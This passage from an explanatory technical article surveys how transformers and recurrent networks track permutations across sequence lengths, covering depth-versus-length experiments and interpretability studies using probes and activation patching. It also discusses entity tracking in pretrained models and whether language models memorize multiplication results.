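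The paper also compares extra layers with other ways of adding computation. A transformer can solve the word problem if its number of layers grows as log n. With fixed depth, it stays in TC0 even if its width grows polynomially or it can write up to about log n reasoning tokens.

### How many layers trained transformers needed

These are statements about what some setting of the weights can do, and parity has already shown that training may not find it. Merrill and colleagues tested this in 2024 by measuring how many layers a trained network needs at each length. They used three groups with 60 elements each, so that the number of possible answers was always the same:

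- the even permutations of five objects, which are not solvable
- a solvable group in which order still matters, made from the even permutations of four objects and a dial with five positions
- a dial with 60 positions, where order doesn't matter

The networks had to give the product after every element, and a sequence counted as correct only if all the products were right. This is stricter than the per-state accuracy that Liu and colleagues reported. The training data always included all 3,600 pairs of elements, the complete multiplication table. For each length, Merrill and colleagues looked for the smallest number of layers that reached 90% accuracy.

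For both groups in which order matters, the transformers needed more layers as the sequences got longer. The theory predicts this for the five objects, but not for the solvable group, whose elements TC0 circuits can multiply in constant depth. Merrill and colleagues consider two explanations: transformers may be unable to express the constant-depth solution, or training may fail to find it. Liu and colleagues' theorem about solvable machines favours the second, though their constant-depth method can need so many layers that a network might do better with another method anyway. Under either explanation, a depth requirement that grows with length is evidence about the method a network has learned, but doesn't show that the task is NC1-hard.

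Merrill and Sabharwal measured the relation between depth and length more precisely for *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*. They trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million sequences of even permutations of five objects. For each network they found the last position in the sequence at which it still gave the right product at least 95% of the time. Taking the best run at each depth, they fitted the line

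d = 4.8·log2 n − 15.8,

where d is the number of layers and n the length reached. The fit is close (r² = 0.93), and it implies that every 4.8 extra layers double the length. The next table compares the lengths on this line with those that the paper's own construction guarantees.

| Layers | Length on the fitted line | Length the construction guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 23 | 1 |
| 12 | 55 | 2 |
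| 18 | 132 | 8 |
| 24 | 313 | 16 |

Merrill and Sabharwal emphasize that the slope of 4.8 layers per doubling of length is close to the theoretical 4, but this is weak evidence that the trained networks carry out the construction in the proof. The networks reached much greater lengths than the construction does with the same number of layers. Six layers were enough for 23 permutations, which takes five rounds of pairwise merging, so these networks needed little more than one layer per round. The next 18 layers added fewer than four doublings. Difficulties in training the deeper networks could also have produced the similar slope.

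Networks could not learn from long sequences directly, so Merrill and Sabharwal started with sequences of length 2 and doubled the length in stages, which may itself favour solutions that work by doubling. The first five networks with 24 layers were still accurate on sequences of 128 permutations, the longest they had trained on, so finding where accuracy dropped required later runs with training sequences of up to 512.

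Increasing width helped far less than increasing depth. Doubling the width of a six-layer network from 512 to 1,024 added only about seven permutations, from 23 to 30. If each further doubling added as many, a six-layer network would need a width of about 2^49 to match one with 24 layers. This extrapolation goes absurdly far beyond the data, but it illustrates how poorly width substitutes for depth.

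### Models that carry a state from step to step

A recurrent network updates its state vector with every token, so even one layer makes n serial updates on n tokens. To track five cups, it only has to store their current arrangement, one of 120 possibilities, and update it with each shuffle. In the 2024 experiments by Merrill and colleagues, a single-layer recurrent network solved the task at every length tested, for all three groups.

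Recurrent networks with a non-linear update are slow to train because, as Mishra and colleagues explain, they have to process the tokens of a training text one after another. Linear recurrent networks avoid this because their update multiplies the state by a matrix, and a computer can combine the matrices in pairs, as it can combine shuffles.

Whether a linear network can track five cups depends on which matrices it allows. S4 uses the same matrix at every step, and Mamba's matrix only rescales each entry of the state separately. Merrill and colleagues proved that both designs stay in TC0, and in their experiments both needed more layers for longer sequences, as transformers did. One layer was enough when the whole matrix could depend on the input.

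To swap two entries of the state, the matrix must also have a negative eigenvalue, because a swap multiplies the difference between the entries by −1. The *Olmo Hybrid* model's settings allow negative eigenvalues, unlike those of some similar models.

In the paper on that model, Merrill and colleagues tested its effect with small four-layer networks. Each network read a short program that repeatedly reassigns five variables, then gave the value of one of them. The networks were trained on programs with up to 64 updates and tested on programs with up to 128. The linear recurrent network and a hybrid whose last layer was attention were nearly perfect at all lengths, while the transformer's accuracy fell quickly as the programs got longer. Without negative eigenvalues, the recurrent network scored 21% at 64 updates and 22% at 128, close to the 20% expected from guessing among five values.

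The same paper uses Barrington's translation to prove that a hybrid model can solve every problem in NC1 if its input ends with enough blank tokens. The attention layers write the sequence of swaps into the blank positions, and the recurrent layers multiply them.

Other comparisons from 2026 point the same way:

- Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, wrote permutations as lines of code, with print statements that reveal parts of the state. Linear recurrent networks with suitable matrices learned the task and transformers failed.
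- *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) introduces a transformer that feeds its final state at each token back in at the next one. On sequences of swaps eight times as long as those in training, it gave the right arrangement of five objects 97% of the time. An ordinary transformer scored under 1%, and guessing among 120 arrangements gives 0.8%.

Another experiment in the second paper varied the number of serial updates directly. When the network fed its state back only once every four tokens, its accuracy on 64 swaps dropped from 100% to 20%, while its accuracy on the parity of 64 bits stayed at 99%. This change left 16 serial updates instead of 64, so the network had to combine four inputs in parallel between updates, which is easy for parity and evidently harder for swaps.

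The boundary between TC0 and NC1 doesn't explain all of this, because transformers also do worse than recurrent networks on tasks well inside TC0. In *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026), two recurrent designs remained accurate up to 1,000 steps on permutations of three objects, while the transformer fitted its training sequences but failed on new ones. Liu and colleagues' transformers had learned that task perfectly with seven layers and more data, so the failure probably comes from training.

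Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, measured how much training data networks need, mostly using sums modulo some number. For sums modulo 5 with up to 20 terms, a six-layer transformer needed about 2 million training examples if it had to give each running total in place, but only 1,700 if it could write the totals out after the input. They also found that transformers learn a separate solution for each length. Training at one length helped little at other lengths and sometimes did harm. This is consistent with a transformer's success not extending beyond its training lengths, including on tasks that constant-depth circuits can solve.

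Recurrent models can also fail on long sequences. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (2024) reports that some linear recurrent networks fail beyond a certain length, probably because small errors in the learned matrices make the state shrink toward zero or grow without limit. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) reports that repeating layers extends the range much more than enlarging a fixed-depth transformer does, but that accuracy still approaches chance on much longer sequences.

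### More shuffles than layers

Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) argue in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* that a transformer should run out of layers. The state after each step depends on the previous state and the next input. Within a forward pass, results only move up the layers, so if the network computes the states one after another, each has to be computed in a higher layer than the one before, until no layers are left. Reasoning tokens remove this limit, while repeating the layers only raises it.

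The argument also explains how a model can fail long before it runs out of layers. In a story about a fishing trip, a model may work out the "river" meaning of "bank" only in its deeper layers, where the lower layers at later words cannot use it. Mozer and colleagues give an example in which a model first gives advice on footwear for the river bank, then answers that the bank very likely has a cash machine.

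However, the argument only applies to networks that compute the states in order, and parallel composition doesn't do that. Mozer and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe how a transformer can compute the parity of n bits in about log2 n layers by combining pairs. Combining pairs works for cups because the combined effect of a thousand shuffles is still one of 120 permutations, no harder to describe than a single shuffle. For other kinds of state, such as a large memory that every line of a program can change, the description of a combined update may grow with the number of steps, and then combining pairs helps little. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* notes that if another widely believed conjecture (NC ≠ P) is true, transformers can't solve some problems, such as evaluating an arbitrary circuit, even when the number of layers grows as log n.

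Test results can show whether a network tracks the five cups by working through the shuffles in order. Suppose each serial stage can bring at most one more shuffle into the result. A network with D stages then leaves out at least n − D of the n shuffles. If the shuffles are independent and uniformly random, leaving out even one makes all 120 final arrangements equally likely given the rest, so the answer is right with probability 1/120 (1/60 if the shuffles are limited to even permutations). If a network does much better than that on sequences with more shuffles than it has stages, it is not executing one step per stage.

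The trained transformers pass this test easily. If attention and the feed-forward network count as separate stages, a six-layer transformer has 12 stages, yet by the fitted line it can track 23 permutations at 95% accuracy. The 24-layer networks have 48 stages and tracked at least 128 permutations. Liu and colleagues' best seven-layer network had 14 stages and gave every state correctly on sequences of 100 even permutations.

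The inference assumes that the tester has counted the serial stages correctly. Reasoning tokens, recurrent layers, repeated layers and answers of several tokens all add stages. Revealing the current state within the prompt, as programs with print statements do, has a similar effect, because the model only needs to track the shuffles after the last reveal. Blank tokens in the prompt add no serial stages, since the network processes them in parallel with the other tokens.

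It also assumes that every step affects the answer. If the moves are random swaps, leaving one out reduces accuracy to 10%, because there are ten possible swaps and each leads to a different arrangement. But if the question is about a single cup, many swaps don't matter. A random swap of two of the five cups involves a given cup with probability 2/5, and attention can jump to the next swap that affects the cup's current place. A test with 50 swaps then has only about 20 steps that matter, which a network with 24 layers could execute one by one.

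The conclusion only rules out possibilities and doesn't show whether a network merges shuffles in pairs, looks up longer fragments or does something else. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) and similar studies examine this question by looking inside the networks. Memorization of whole sequences is worth ruling out separately. There are about 8 × 10^40 sequences of 23 even permutations, so a training set of 100 million sequences contains almost none of them. At length 4 there are only 13 million, and the training set could cover them all.

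The inference doesn't apply when there are fewer shuffles than layers. A language model with 80 layers that answers a puzzle with ten shuffles might be executing them one at a time.

### Measuring length at several depths

According to the bounded-size explanation, a transformer solves the word problem because the instances are short enough for an exact shortcut to fit into its layers. A single score isn't enough to test this. A tester can instead plot accuracy against length for networks of several depths, because the explanations differ in how extra layers should affect the longest length that a network solves.

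| How the network works | Effect of extra layers on the length it can solve |
|---|---|
| One step per stage | Each layer adds a fixed number of shuffles |
| Parallel composition | Every few layers multiply the length by a fixed factor |
| A constant-depth method | None, once the network is deep enough for the method |
| Memorized sequences | Little, because each further shuffle multiplies the number of sequences by 120 |
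| A separate solution for each trained length | None beyond the longest length in training |

Distinguishing linear from exponential growth requires comparing networks whose depths are far enough apart. Suppose that a six-layer network can track 23 shuffles. If length grew in proportion to depth, 12 layers would track 46 and 24 layers 92, whereas Merrill and Sabharwal's fitted line gives 55 and 313. The difference at 12 layers could easily be noise, but the difference at 24 layers is clear. Their first 24-layer networks reached 128 shuffles, the limit of their training data, which is more than the 92 that proportional growth predicts. For this task and these lengths, the results therefore support parallel composition, or another method in which each round multiplies the length covered, over any method that adds a fixed number of shuffles per layer.

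The width results allow the same comparison. Doubling a network's width roughly quadruples its parameters, so it might store four times as many sequences. But each additional even permutation multiplies the number of possible sequences by 60. Storage alone therefore could not explain a gain of even one permutation per doubling, and the six-layer networks gained seven.

The shape of each accuracy curve also helps identify the model's method. If the model uses an exact shortcut but has too few layers for longer sequences, accuracy should be nearly perfect up to some length and then drop clearly. Adding layers should move the drop to greater lengths. If the model uses a rule with a small, independent chance of error at each shuffle, accuracy declines steadily from the start. With a 1% chance of error, for example, accuracy is 90% after 10 shuffles and 37% after 100.

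The test works only if the training sequences are longer than the length at which the tester expects the drop. Otherwise every network may fail just past its training length, whatever its depth. Each depth also needs several training runs, because a single unlucky run can look like a limit of the architecture. A solvable group with the same number of elements makes a good control. If its curves shift with depth in the same way, as the 2024 results suggest they may, then the networks are using a method whose depth grows with length, even where the theory doesn't require one.

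The test is harder to apply to finished language models because nobody can change their depth and keep everything else the same. The larger models in a family usually have more layers, but they are also usually wider and trained differently. If the drop occurs at a greater length in one model than in another, that is therefore weaker evidence than the same shift between small networks that differ only in depth.

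## Looking inside models that track permutations

Plotting accuracy against length can show that a transformer does not work through shuffles one at a time, but not what it does instead. Different methods can get the same test score but fail on different inputs. To tell the methods apart, researchers have to examine the vectors the network computes between its first and last layers.

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), Li, Guo and Andreas trained language models to track permutations of three or five objects, then checked which of four candidate methods matched the patterns inside the networks.

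### Four candidate methods

In step-by-step simulation, each layer applies one more shuffle, so the arrangement after ten shuffles first appears around layer ten.

A constant-depth method finishes after a fixed number of layers, however many shuffles there are. The toy-train calculation, which counts reversals and then adds up signed moves, is such a method for three objects. For five objects, a constant-depth method that works at every length can exist only if TC0 and NC1 are equal.

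With parallel composition, which Li, Guo and Andreas call the associative algorithm, each layer doubles the number of shuffles a position covers, so 100 shuffles take seven layers.

They also describe a variant they had not seen anyone propose, the parity-associative algorithm. The network first works out whether each arrangement is an even or an odd permutation, which takes only a few layers because it just requires counting the odd shuffles. It then finds the rest of the answer by combining neighbours, as in parallel composition. Parity rules out half of the arrangements, so it supplies one of the 2.6 bits needed to identify an arrangement of three objects, or one of the 6.9 bits needed for five.

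### Reading vectors and replacing them

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a network's internal vectors without changing the network. Suppose a model has read eight shuffles of three cups, and the vector at the eighth position after some layer has 768 numbers. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of these numbers for each of the six possible arrangements and picks the arrangement with the highest sum. The researcher fits the weights on some sequences and tests them on others. If the probe is nearly always right on the test sequences, the vector contains the arrangement in an easily extracted form.

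That doesn't mean the network extracts it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, explains that a probe may detect something that only correlates with the property of interest, and that later layers may never use what the probe finds. A flexible enough probe can score well by exploiting noise.

Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in its vectors. For example, two sequences of eight shuffles might differ only in the first shuffle, which swaps the first two cups in one sequence and leaves them in place in the other. The two sequences always end in different arrangements. The researcher runs the model on the first sequence and stores its vectors, then runs it on the second and overwrites some of the vectors with the stored ones. If the model now gives the first sequence's answer, the replaced vectors carried the difference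 between the sequences, and the rest of the network used it.

The usual score is based on the log-probability of the first answer minus that of the second. Suppose this difference is 6 when the model reads the first sequence, −6 when it reads the second and 3 after patching. Patching has then closed 9 of the 12 points between the two runs, which gives a score of 0.75.

Working one layer at a time, Li, Guo and Andreas overwrote the layer's output at every position from the start of the sequence up to a chosen point. The patch has to reach the position through which the first shuffle affects the final answer. With parallel composition, this is position 1 before the first layer, position 2 after one layer, position 4 after two and position 8 after three. With step-by-step simulation, the positions would be 1, 2, 3 and 4.

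The table gives the idealized predictions for a sequence of 100 shuffles. Numbers that would exceed 100 stop there.

| Method | Positions the patch must cover after layer l | Arrangements a probe can read after layer l |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step simulation | l + 1 | l + 1 |
| Constant depth | 1 up to a fixed layer, then all | all, from a fixed layer on |
| Parallel composition | 2^l | 2^l |
| Parity first | 2^l if both final arrangements have the same parity; otherwise all, from an early layer on | 2^l, but all parities from an early layer on |

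### Two methods in the trained models

For each group, Li, Guo and Andreas generated a million different sequences of 100 random permutations and used 90% of the sequences for training. The models had to give the arrangement after every permutation. Most experiments started from Pythia-160M, a 12-layer language model already trained on ordinary text. Others used GPT-2 models, other model sizes or random starting weights.

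With both three and five objects, the trained models fell into two main clusters, one with the patterns of parallel composition and the other with those of the parity-first method. Sometimes two runs that differed only in the order of the training examples ended up in different clusters. Probing and patching always placed a given model in the same cluster, which is reassuring because the two techniques can go wrong in different ways.

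The best evidence for a separate parity computation comes from patching between pairs of sequences that end in arrangements of opposite parity. In the middle layers of a parity-first model, patching produced predictions that had the wrong parity but still reflected part of the rest of the answer. It therefore separated parity from other information that a model using plain parallel composition computes together with it. Probe results are also consistent with a separate parity computation. At about the second layer of a parity-first model for three objects, the probe gave the correct arrangement a probability of one third, as expected if the vector contains only the parity.

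Attention also differed between the clusters. In a parity-first model for three objects, one head in an early layer gave significantly more weight to odd permutations than to even ones at 90% of the sequence lengths examined. The highest figure for any head in a model using parallel composition was 3%. With five objects, the figures were 84% and 6%.

It is less clear how the parity-first models find the rest of the answer. With three objects, the vectors for the six arrangements formed a triangular prism, with the even arrangements on one triangular face and the odd ones on the other. The even arrangement opposite each odd one varied from run to run. With five objects, Li, Guo and Andreas found only four clusters, which depended on the position of a single object. They suspect that this part of the computation is brittle and may rely on heuristics or memorized cases.

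Complexity theory would have predicted only part of this. A 12-layer model can't simulate 100 permutations step by step, though it could simulate the first dozen that way. For five objects, the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ implies nothing about sequences of length 100. For three objects, the theory allows a constant-depth method, but no model used one. The parity-first models completed the first of the two stages in the toy-train calculation by computing the parities in a few layers, but then they combined neighbours where a second count would have been enough.

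### What tips a model toward one method

Which method a model learned depended a lot on its architecture and starting weights, but hardly at all on its size. GPT-2 models split about evenly between parallel composition and the parity-first method, whether or not they had been pretrained on text. Pretrained Pythia models tended toward parallel composition, while those that started from random weights tended toward the parity-first method.

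Li, Guo and Andreas could also influence which method a model learned by first training it on another task. Models first trained to predict only the parity of the final arrangement went on to learn the parity-first method. This included pretrained Pythia models, which otherwise tended to learn parallel composition. Models first trained to predict the next token in artificial documents, in which some permutations were much more common than others, always learned parallel composition. Documents of uniformly random permutations had no effect, so the extra training alone was not the cause.

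The two kinds of model differ early in training. Parity-first models learn the parities for all 100 positions before they make much progress on the arrangements. In the other models, accuracy on both improves together, first on short sequences and then on longer ones.

### Where the two methods part on longer sequences

Both kinds of model are nearly perfect up to some sequence length, then their accuracy drops steeply. Li, Guo and Andreas recorded the length at which accuracy falls below 98%, separately for the exact arrangement and for its parity. The two lengths are equal in models that use parallel composition. In models that use the parity-first method, the parity stays correct for longer than the exact arrangement, which usually fails sooner than it does with parallel composition.

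Five GPT-2 models trained on sequences of 10 permutations of three objects, then on 25, 50 and 100. After the stage with 25, all five were perfect at that length, so accuracy there did not distinguish the two methods. The two models that used parallel composition could extend their method to 50 permutations, but the three parity-first models could not.

Because of this, a tester can look for signs of the parity-first method without examining the model's internals, by scoring both each answer and its parity. If the parity is still right where the exact arrangement is mostly wrong, the model uses different computations for the two.

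### Replications with other training recipes

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, repeated part of the study. They trained Pythia-160M to track permutations of three objects four times, once from the pretrained weights and three times from random ones. One of the runs from random weights produced a parity-first model, and the other three runs produced models that use parallel composition. They classified the models by the sequence lengths at which accuracy drops, so their results confirm the split in behaviour but do not re-examine the internal patterns.

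Their results for five objects were much less favourable to parallel composition. They trained smaller transformers with 4, 8 and 12 layers from random weights, using 36 combinations of starting weights and data order. None showed the accuracy pattern of parallel composition at any depth. The networks either learned parity first or made no progress. (A single run with the original study's code also stayed at chance, but Zhang and Li used a low-precision number format for it and excluded it from their analysis.)

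Some of these networks never got past the first phase, which Zhang and Li explain with a more general version of the parity account. They prove that a model that ignores the order of three or more moves, and only counts how often each one occurs, can reliably work out only which class of permutations the result belongs to. The permutations of five objects fall into two such classes, even and odd. The even permutations of four objects fall into three classes of four permutations each.

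A model that knows the class and guesses within it should have an accuracy of one divided by the class size. For the even permutations of four objects, one model named the right class 99.96% of the time and the right arrangement 24.98% of the time. For all permutations of five objects, exact accuracy was close to 1/60 in most runs, twice the chance level. The even permutations of five objects are a good control because they all fall into one class, so counting doesn't help. On these, the networks stayed at chance beyond the first few positions. Shuffling the earlier moves changed the models' predictions very little at these lengths, as expected if they were counting.

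More training does not necessarily fix this. After five million updates on permutations of four objects, one transformer tracked only the first nine moves exactly. Beyond the ninth move, it still tracked little more than the parity.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) also reports that some transformers failed to learn the hardest kind of state tracking, even on sequences like those in training. So transformers can learn parallel composition for five objects, but whether they do depends heavily on how they are trained.

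### What an intervention leaves open

Li, Guo and Andreas describe the predicted patterns as necessary but not sufficient for each method. A network that merged three neighbours at a time would also produce exponential growth, but at a different rate. The attention patterns in their models form a tree, as parallel composition requires, but with redundant and crossing branches. They think the models use several overlapping trees.

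The patching experiments show where the effect of the first permutation has travelled after each layer, but not that the vector at position 64 contains the exact product of the first 64 permutations. A stricter test would replace only that vector with one from another sequence. If the first 64 permutations of both sequences have the same product, the answer should stay the same. If the products differ, the answer should change to one the researcher can calculate beforehand.

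Zhang and Li ran a test of this kind on recurrent networks that were learning the even permutations of five objects. At one stage of training, the networks' states encode where two of the objects are, which leaves three possible arrangements. In most of the networks, the average state vectors for the 20 possible pairs of places lie close to the corners of a regular dodecahedron in a three-dimensional part of the state. Zhang and Li copied only the components in this small part (seven-dimensional in two of the six networks) from one sequence into another, which then continued with its own remaining moves. Over the next 50 positions, 90% to 99.9% of predictions matched the copied state, updated by those moves. When they copied everything except these components, about as many predictions matched the receiving sequence's own state. This shows where the network stores its state and what it stores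 there, which is more than prefix patching can show.

All of these conclusions rest on assumptions. *Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability research, lists three for activation patching: that the components under study account for every pathway to the answer, that the patch doesn't activate a normally dormant parallel circuit, and that the behavioural score reflects the causal property the researcher cares about. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) adds that a pathway can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary, and that a mechanism found on the tested prompts may not be at work on others. This last point applies to the 2025 study, which used random permutations, so its results don't show what the same models would do with a sequence of 100 identical swaps.

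Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute whether exactly one of two bits is 1. They tried every way of matching groups of neurons to the intermediate steps of two different algorithms. Each algorithm passed the intervention test perfectly in several places, so the test could not determine which algorithm the network was using, or where.

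It is hard to judge how much this threatens the work on permutations. The candidate methods there make different predictions across 12 layers and 100 positions, which leaves less room for a false match than in a network with six hidden neurons, but a larger network also has many more places to find one. The evidence seems sufficient to distinguish step-by-step simulation from methods whose reach grows exponentially with depth. It is much weaker for distinguishing between close variants of parallel composition.

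### Models without special training

The networks described so far were all trained on permutations. Pretrained language models without this training seem to work differently, at least on stories about objects in boxes.

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, tested CodeLlama-13B, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-2-2B on stories that list the contents of seven boxes, describe objects being added, removed or moved, and then ask what one box contains. If CodeLlama kept a full record of the boxes up to date as it read, a probe on its last vector should find the location of every object. For the objects in the story, such probes were right less than 30% of the time. Probes that only had to tell whether an object was in the box the story asked about were right almost 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

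The model didn't work through the changes layer by layer either. If it had, the box's earlier contents should have been readable in earlier layers than its final contents, and they were not. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant facts in parallel once the question specifies the box. They contrast this with the permutation models of Li, Guo and Andreas, and suspect the difference arises because every operation in the stories names the object it affects.

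That difference also changes how hard the task is. When every operation names its object, the last operation that mentions an object determines where it is. The task in this form therefore doesn't need many serial steps, although Tang and colleagues call it fundamentally sequential, and a model that answers at once is consistent with the theory.

Swapping the contents of two boxes without naming the objects is closer to shuffling cups. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, tested four Gemma and Llama models on stories with three boxes and one such swap. Patching indicated that the models leave the original description unchanged and apply the swap only when they answer, by looking up the object that was originally in the other box. In Gemma2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to answer 89% of the questions correctly, compared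 with 34% for random sets of 38 heads. The finding held with more boxes and with a second, irrelevant swap, but it doesn't show how the models would handle a long series of swaps, because so few steps fit easily into the layers of any of these models.

Tang and colleagues also found information that was present in the model but not used. After a sentence such as "Remove the jar from Box 2", their probes detected the removal at the word for the object and even more clearly at the box number. Erasing this information at the box number did not change the model's answer, but erasing it at the object in an early layer made the jar reappear in the answer. A researcher relying on probes alone would probably have concluded that the model used the information at the box number.

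Because the relevant mark is attached to the object rather than to a particular box, the model in effect removes the object from every box. This always gives the right answer in the original test stories, where each object exists only once. To test cases where this fails, Tang and colleagues wrote new stories. In one kind, the hat is in Box 3, the text says to remove the hat from Box 0, and the question is about Box 3. CodeLlama-13B wrongly left out the object in 84% of these stories and Llama-3.1-70B in 49%. Erasing the mark made the model include the object in about 60% of the failures.

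## Multiplication and memorized fragments

Language models have long been good at multiplying small numbers without written steps and bad at multiplying large ones. Multiplication is in TC0, so the NC1 argument about the limits of a single forward pass does not predict either result.

Long multiplication multiplies every digit of one n-digit number by every digit of the other and adds up n shifted rows. The digit products don't depend on each other, so a circuit can compute them all at once, and threshold gates can add up the rows in constant depth. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) lists even the product of n numbers among the operations in TC0.

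Division and long products were much harder to place there. *Iterated multiplication in VTC0* (2020) recounts the basic idea, which was to calculate with remainders modulo many small primes and reconstruct the result at the end. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) shows that a transformer's entire computation on an input reduces to a single integer division, so division is as hard as anything a transformer can do in one pass.

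*How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer of constant depth can multiply n-digit numbers, printing the product token by token, if its precision grows as log n and its width as n². If every value has a fixed number of bits, no polynomial width is enough, and the proof of this doesn't rely on any unproven conjecture. The paper treats 32-bit numbers as a realistic case of log precision and 4-bit numbers as fixed precision.

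### Computation graphs and overlap with training

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested language models on multiplication and two other tasks. One was a logic puzzle about houses and their residents. In the other, the model got a list of integers from −5 to 5 and had to pick the entries with the highest sum, without picking two adjacent ones.

They described each problem as a computation graph, with a node for every intermediate result and arrows from each result to those that use it. For 7 × 49, the graph contains 7 × 9 = 63, the written 3, the carried 6, then 7 × 4 + 6 = 34 and the answer 343. The length of the longest path measures how many steps must be done in order.

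However, such a graph describes only one method, and a shallower one may exist. In the list task, the graph gets deeper with every entry. Another method works from the end of the list and tracks d, the amount by which the best sum rises when one more entry becomes available. If the new entry is a and the previous value was d′, then d = max(0, a − d′). Since d is always a whole number from 0 to 5, there are only six states. A larger d′ never gives a larger d, so the only reversible change that a series of steps can make is to reverse the order of some states, which a parity count can track. Picking the entries afterwards takes one switch that each entry either flips or resets. Memory cells and parity counters are therefore enough, so this task is in TC0 too. Dziri and colleagues write that all their tasks belong to a class that transformers can express.

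The graphs are more useful for measuring overlap with the training data. Dziri and colleagues took each node, along with everything that feeds into it, and looked for the same piece, with the same numbers, in the training examples. For example, the piece that ends in 34 above also occurs in 7 × 149. The pieces of a test problem's calculation had appeared in training significantly more often when the model answered correctly than when it answered wrongly. They conclude that models largely match memorized pieces instead of applying a general method.

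That is plausible, but the evidence is only correlational. Pieces with zeros and small carries may be both more common and easier. The measure also requires the model to write out its calculation, so it provides little evidence about answers given without reasoning tokens.

Another of their results is more relevant to immediate answers. On four-digit by two-digit problems, a size absent from training, 82.3% of the correct answers came after written work with at least one mistake. Those answers can't have followed from the written steps alone. Dziri and colleagues suspect that the models had seen many of the products in pretraining. Alternatively, the models may have computed the product within the forward passes without using the faulty text.

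### Four-digit products in 2023 and 2026

In early 2023, GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time and two four-digit numbers only 4% of the time, according to Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* (2025). It solved every puzzle with two houses and two attributes, 10% of those with four of each, and none of those with five of each.

Dziri and colleagues explain such declines partly by independent errors that accumulate from step to step. But the drop in multiplication is too steep for that alone. A three-digit problem requires nine single-digit products, so if errors were independent, 59% accuracy on these problems would imply about 94% accuracy per product. A four-digit problem requires 16 products, which would give 39% accuracy, not 4%. Tokenization may have contributed, since many models fit at most three digits into one token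 and need two tokens for a four-digit number.

Fine-tuning led to an even sharper cutoff. Dziri and colleagues enumerated all 1.8 million problems that require at most nine single-digit multiplications, held out a tenth for validation and a tenth for testing, and trained GPT-3 on the rest. The model was nearly perfect on held-out problems of the same sizes, but its accuracy on four-digit by three-digit problems was 2%, according to Quanta Magazine. Extending training to about 60 passes through the data, at a cost of $50,000, did not help with larger problems.

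The three-digit problems included both orderings of a product, such as 217 × 348 and 348 × 217, so a held-out problem could also appear in the training set with its factors swapped. If the split was random, about four fifths of the held-out problems did. Recalling those products could account for most of the model's correct answers, but not for its near-perfect accuracy.

Newer models do much better. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models on the same 1,000 random four-digit problems. Each prompt contained ten solved examples and asked for only the answer, with reasoning switched off. The table shows some of the results.

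| Model | Correct four-digit products |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 99.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 92.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.2% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31.5% |

An accuracy of 98.5% corresponds to 99.9% accuracy on each digit product. Accumulating errors still reduce accuracy on longer problems, but training can evidently make errors rare enough for four-digit multiplication. According to Baherwani and colleagues, frontier models cannot multiply five-digit numbers without reasoning tokens.

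The ranking means little. Some models sometimes wrote out reasoning despite the instructions, and the researchers discarded those responses. They could not prevent this in the two GPT models by starting the answer themselves, so the problems left for those models may have been easier than average. Qwen3.5-397B scored 99.3% through an outside provider and 90.6% on the researchers' own servers, where it scored 0% when the prompt contained no solved examples. A seven- or eight-digit product also usually takes several tokens, so these are not tests of a single forward pass.

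Results are worse in other tests. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that no model with little or no reasoning scored above 60% on multiplication, by a measure of relative error. Models with reasoning on did better but used 5,000 to 30,000 tokens on a single calculation.

### Counting the possible problems

The simplest explanation for a correct answer is that the model saw the same problem in training and stored the answer. A tester can often rule this out by counting. Suppose that a test draws uniformly from S possible problems, that the model has stored the answers to M of them, and that it guesses the others with a success rate of g. Its expected accuracy is then

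M/S + (1 − M/S)·g.

There are 120³ sequences of three shuffles of five cups, about 1.7 million, and a training set can easily contain them all. There are about 6 × 10²⁰ sequences of ten shuffles. Even 10¹³ training sequences would cover fewer than two in 100 million of these, so a model that relied on a stored list of answers would do no better than guessing. Accuracy clearly above chance on uniformly random sequences of ten shuffles therefore rules out such a list.

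The count has to match the actual test. If each move swaps two cups, there are ten possible moves and only 10^10 sequences of length ten. A list of that size is long but not out of the question, and a careful tester would use 20 swaps. If the tester takes puzzles from books or websites, the number of theoretically possible puzzles is irrelevant, because training may have included the very ones in the test. (How well a method survives a change in the source of the problems is a separate question.)

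Counting the possible four-digit multiplication problems doesn't settle whether a model has memorized the answers. Dziri and colleagues put the number of problems at 81 million, and the length of a problem with its answer at about 20 tokens. The complete list would be 1.6 billion tokens, a small addition to the trillions on which developers train large models. Each product fits into 27 bits, so storing all the answers takes less than 300 megabytes. Training a model on the complete list would be an odd way to teach multiplication, but a score of 99% doesn't rule it out. There are about 8 × 10^19 ten-digit problems, far too many for a list to help, but the models in the table already struggle with five digits.

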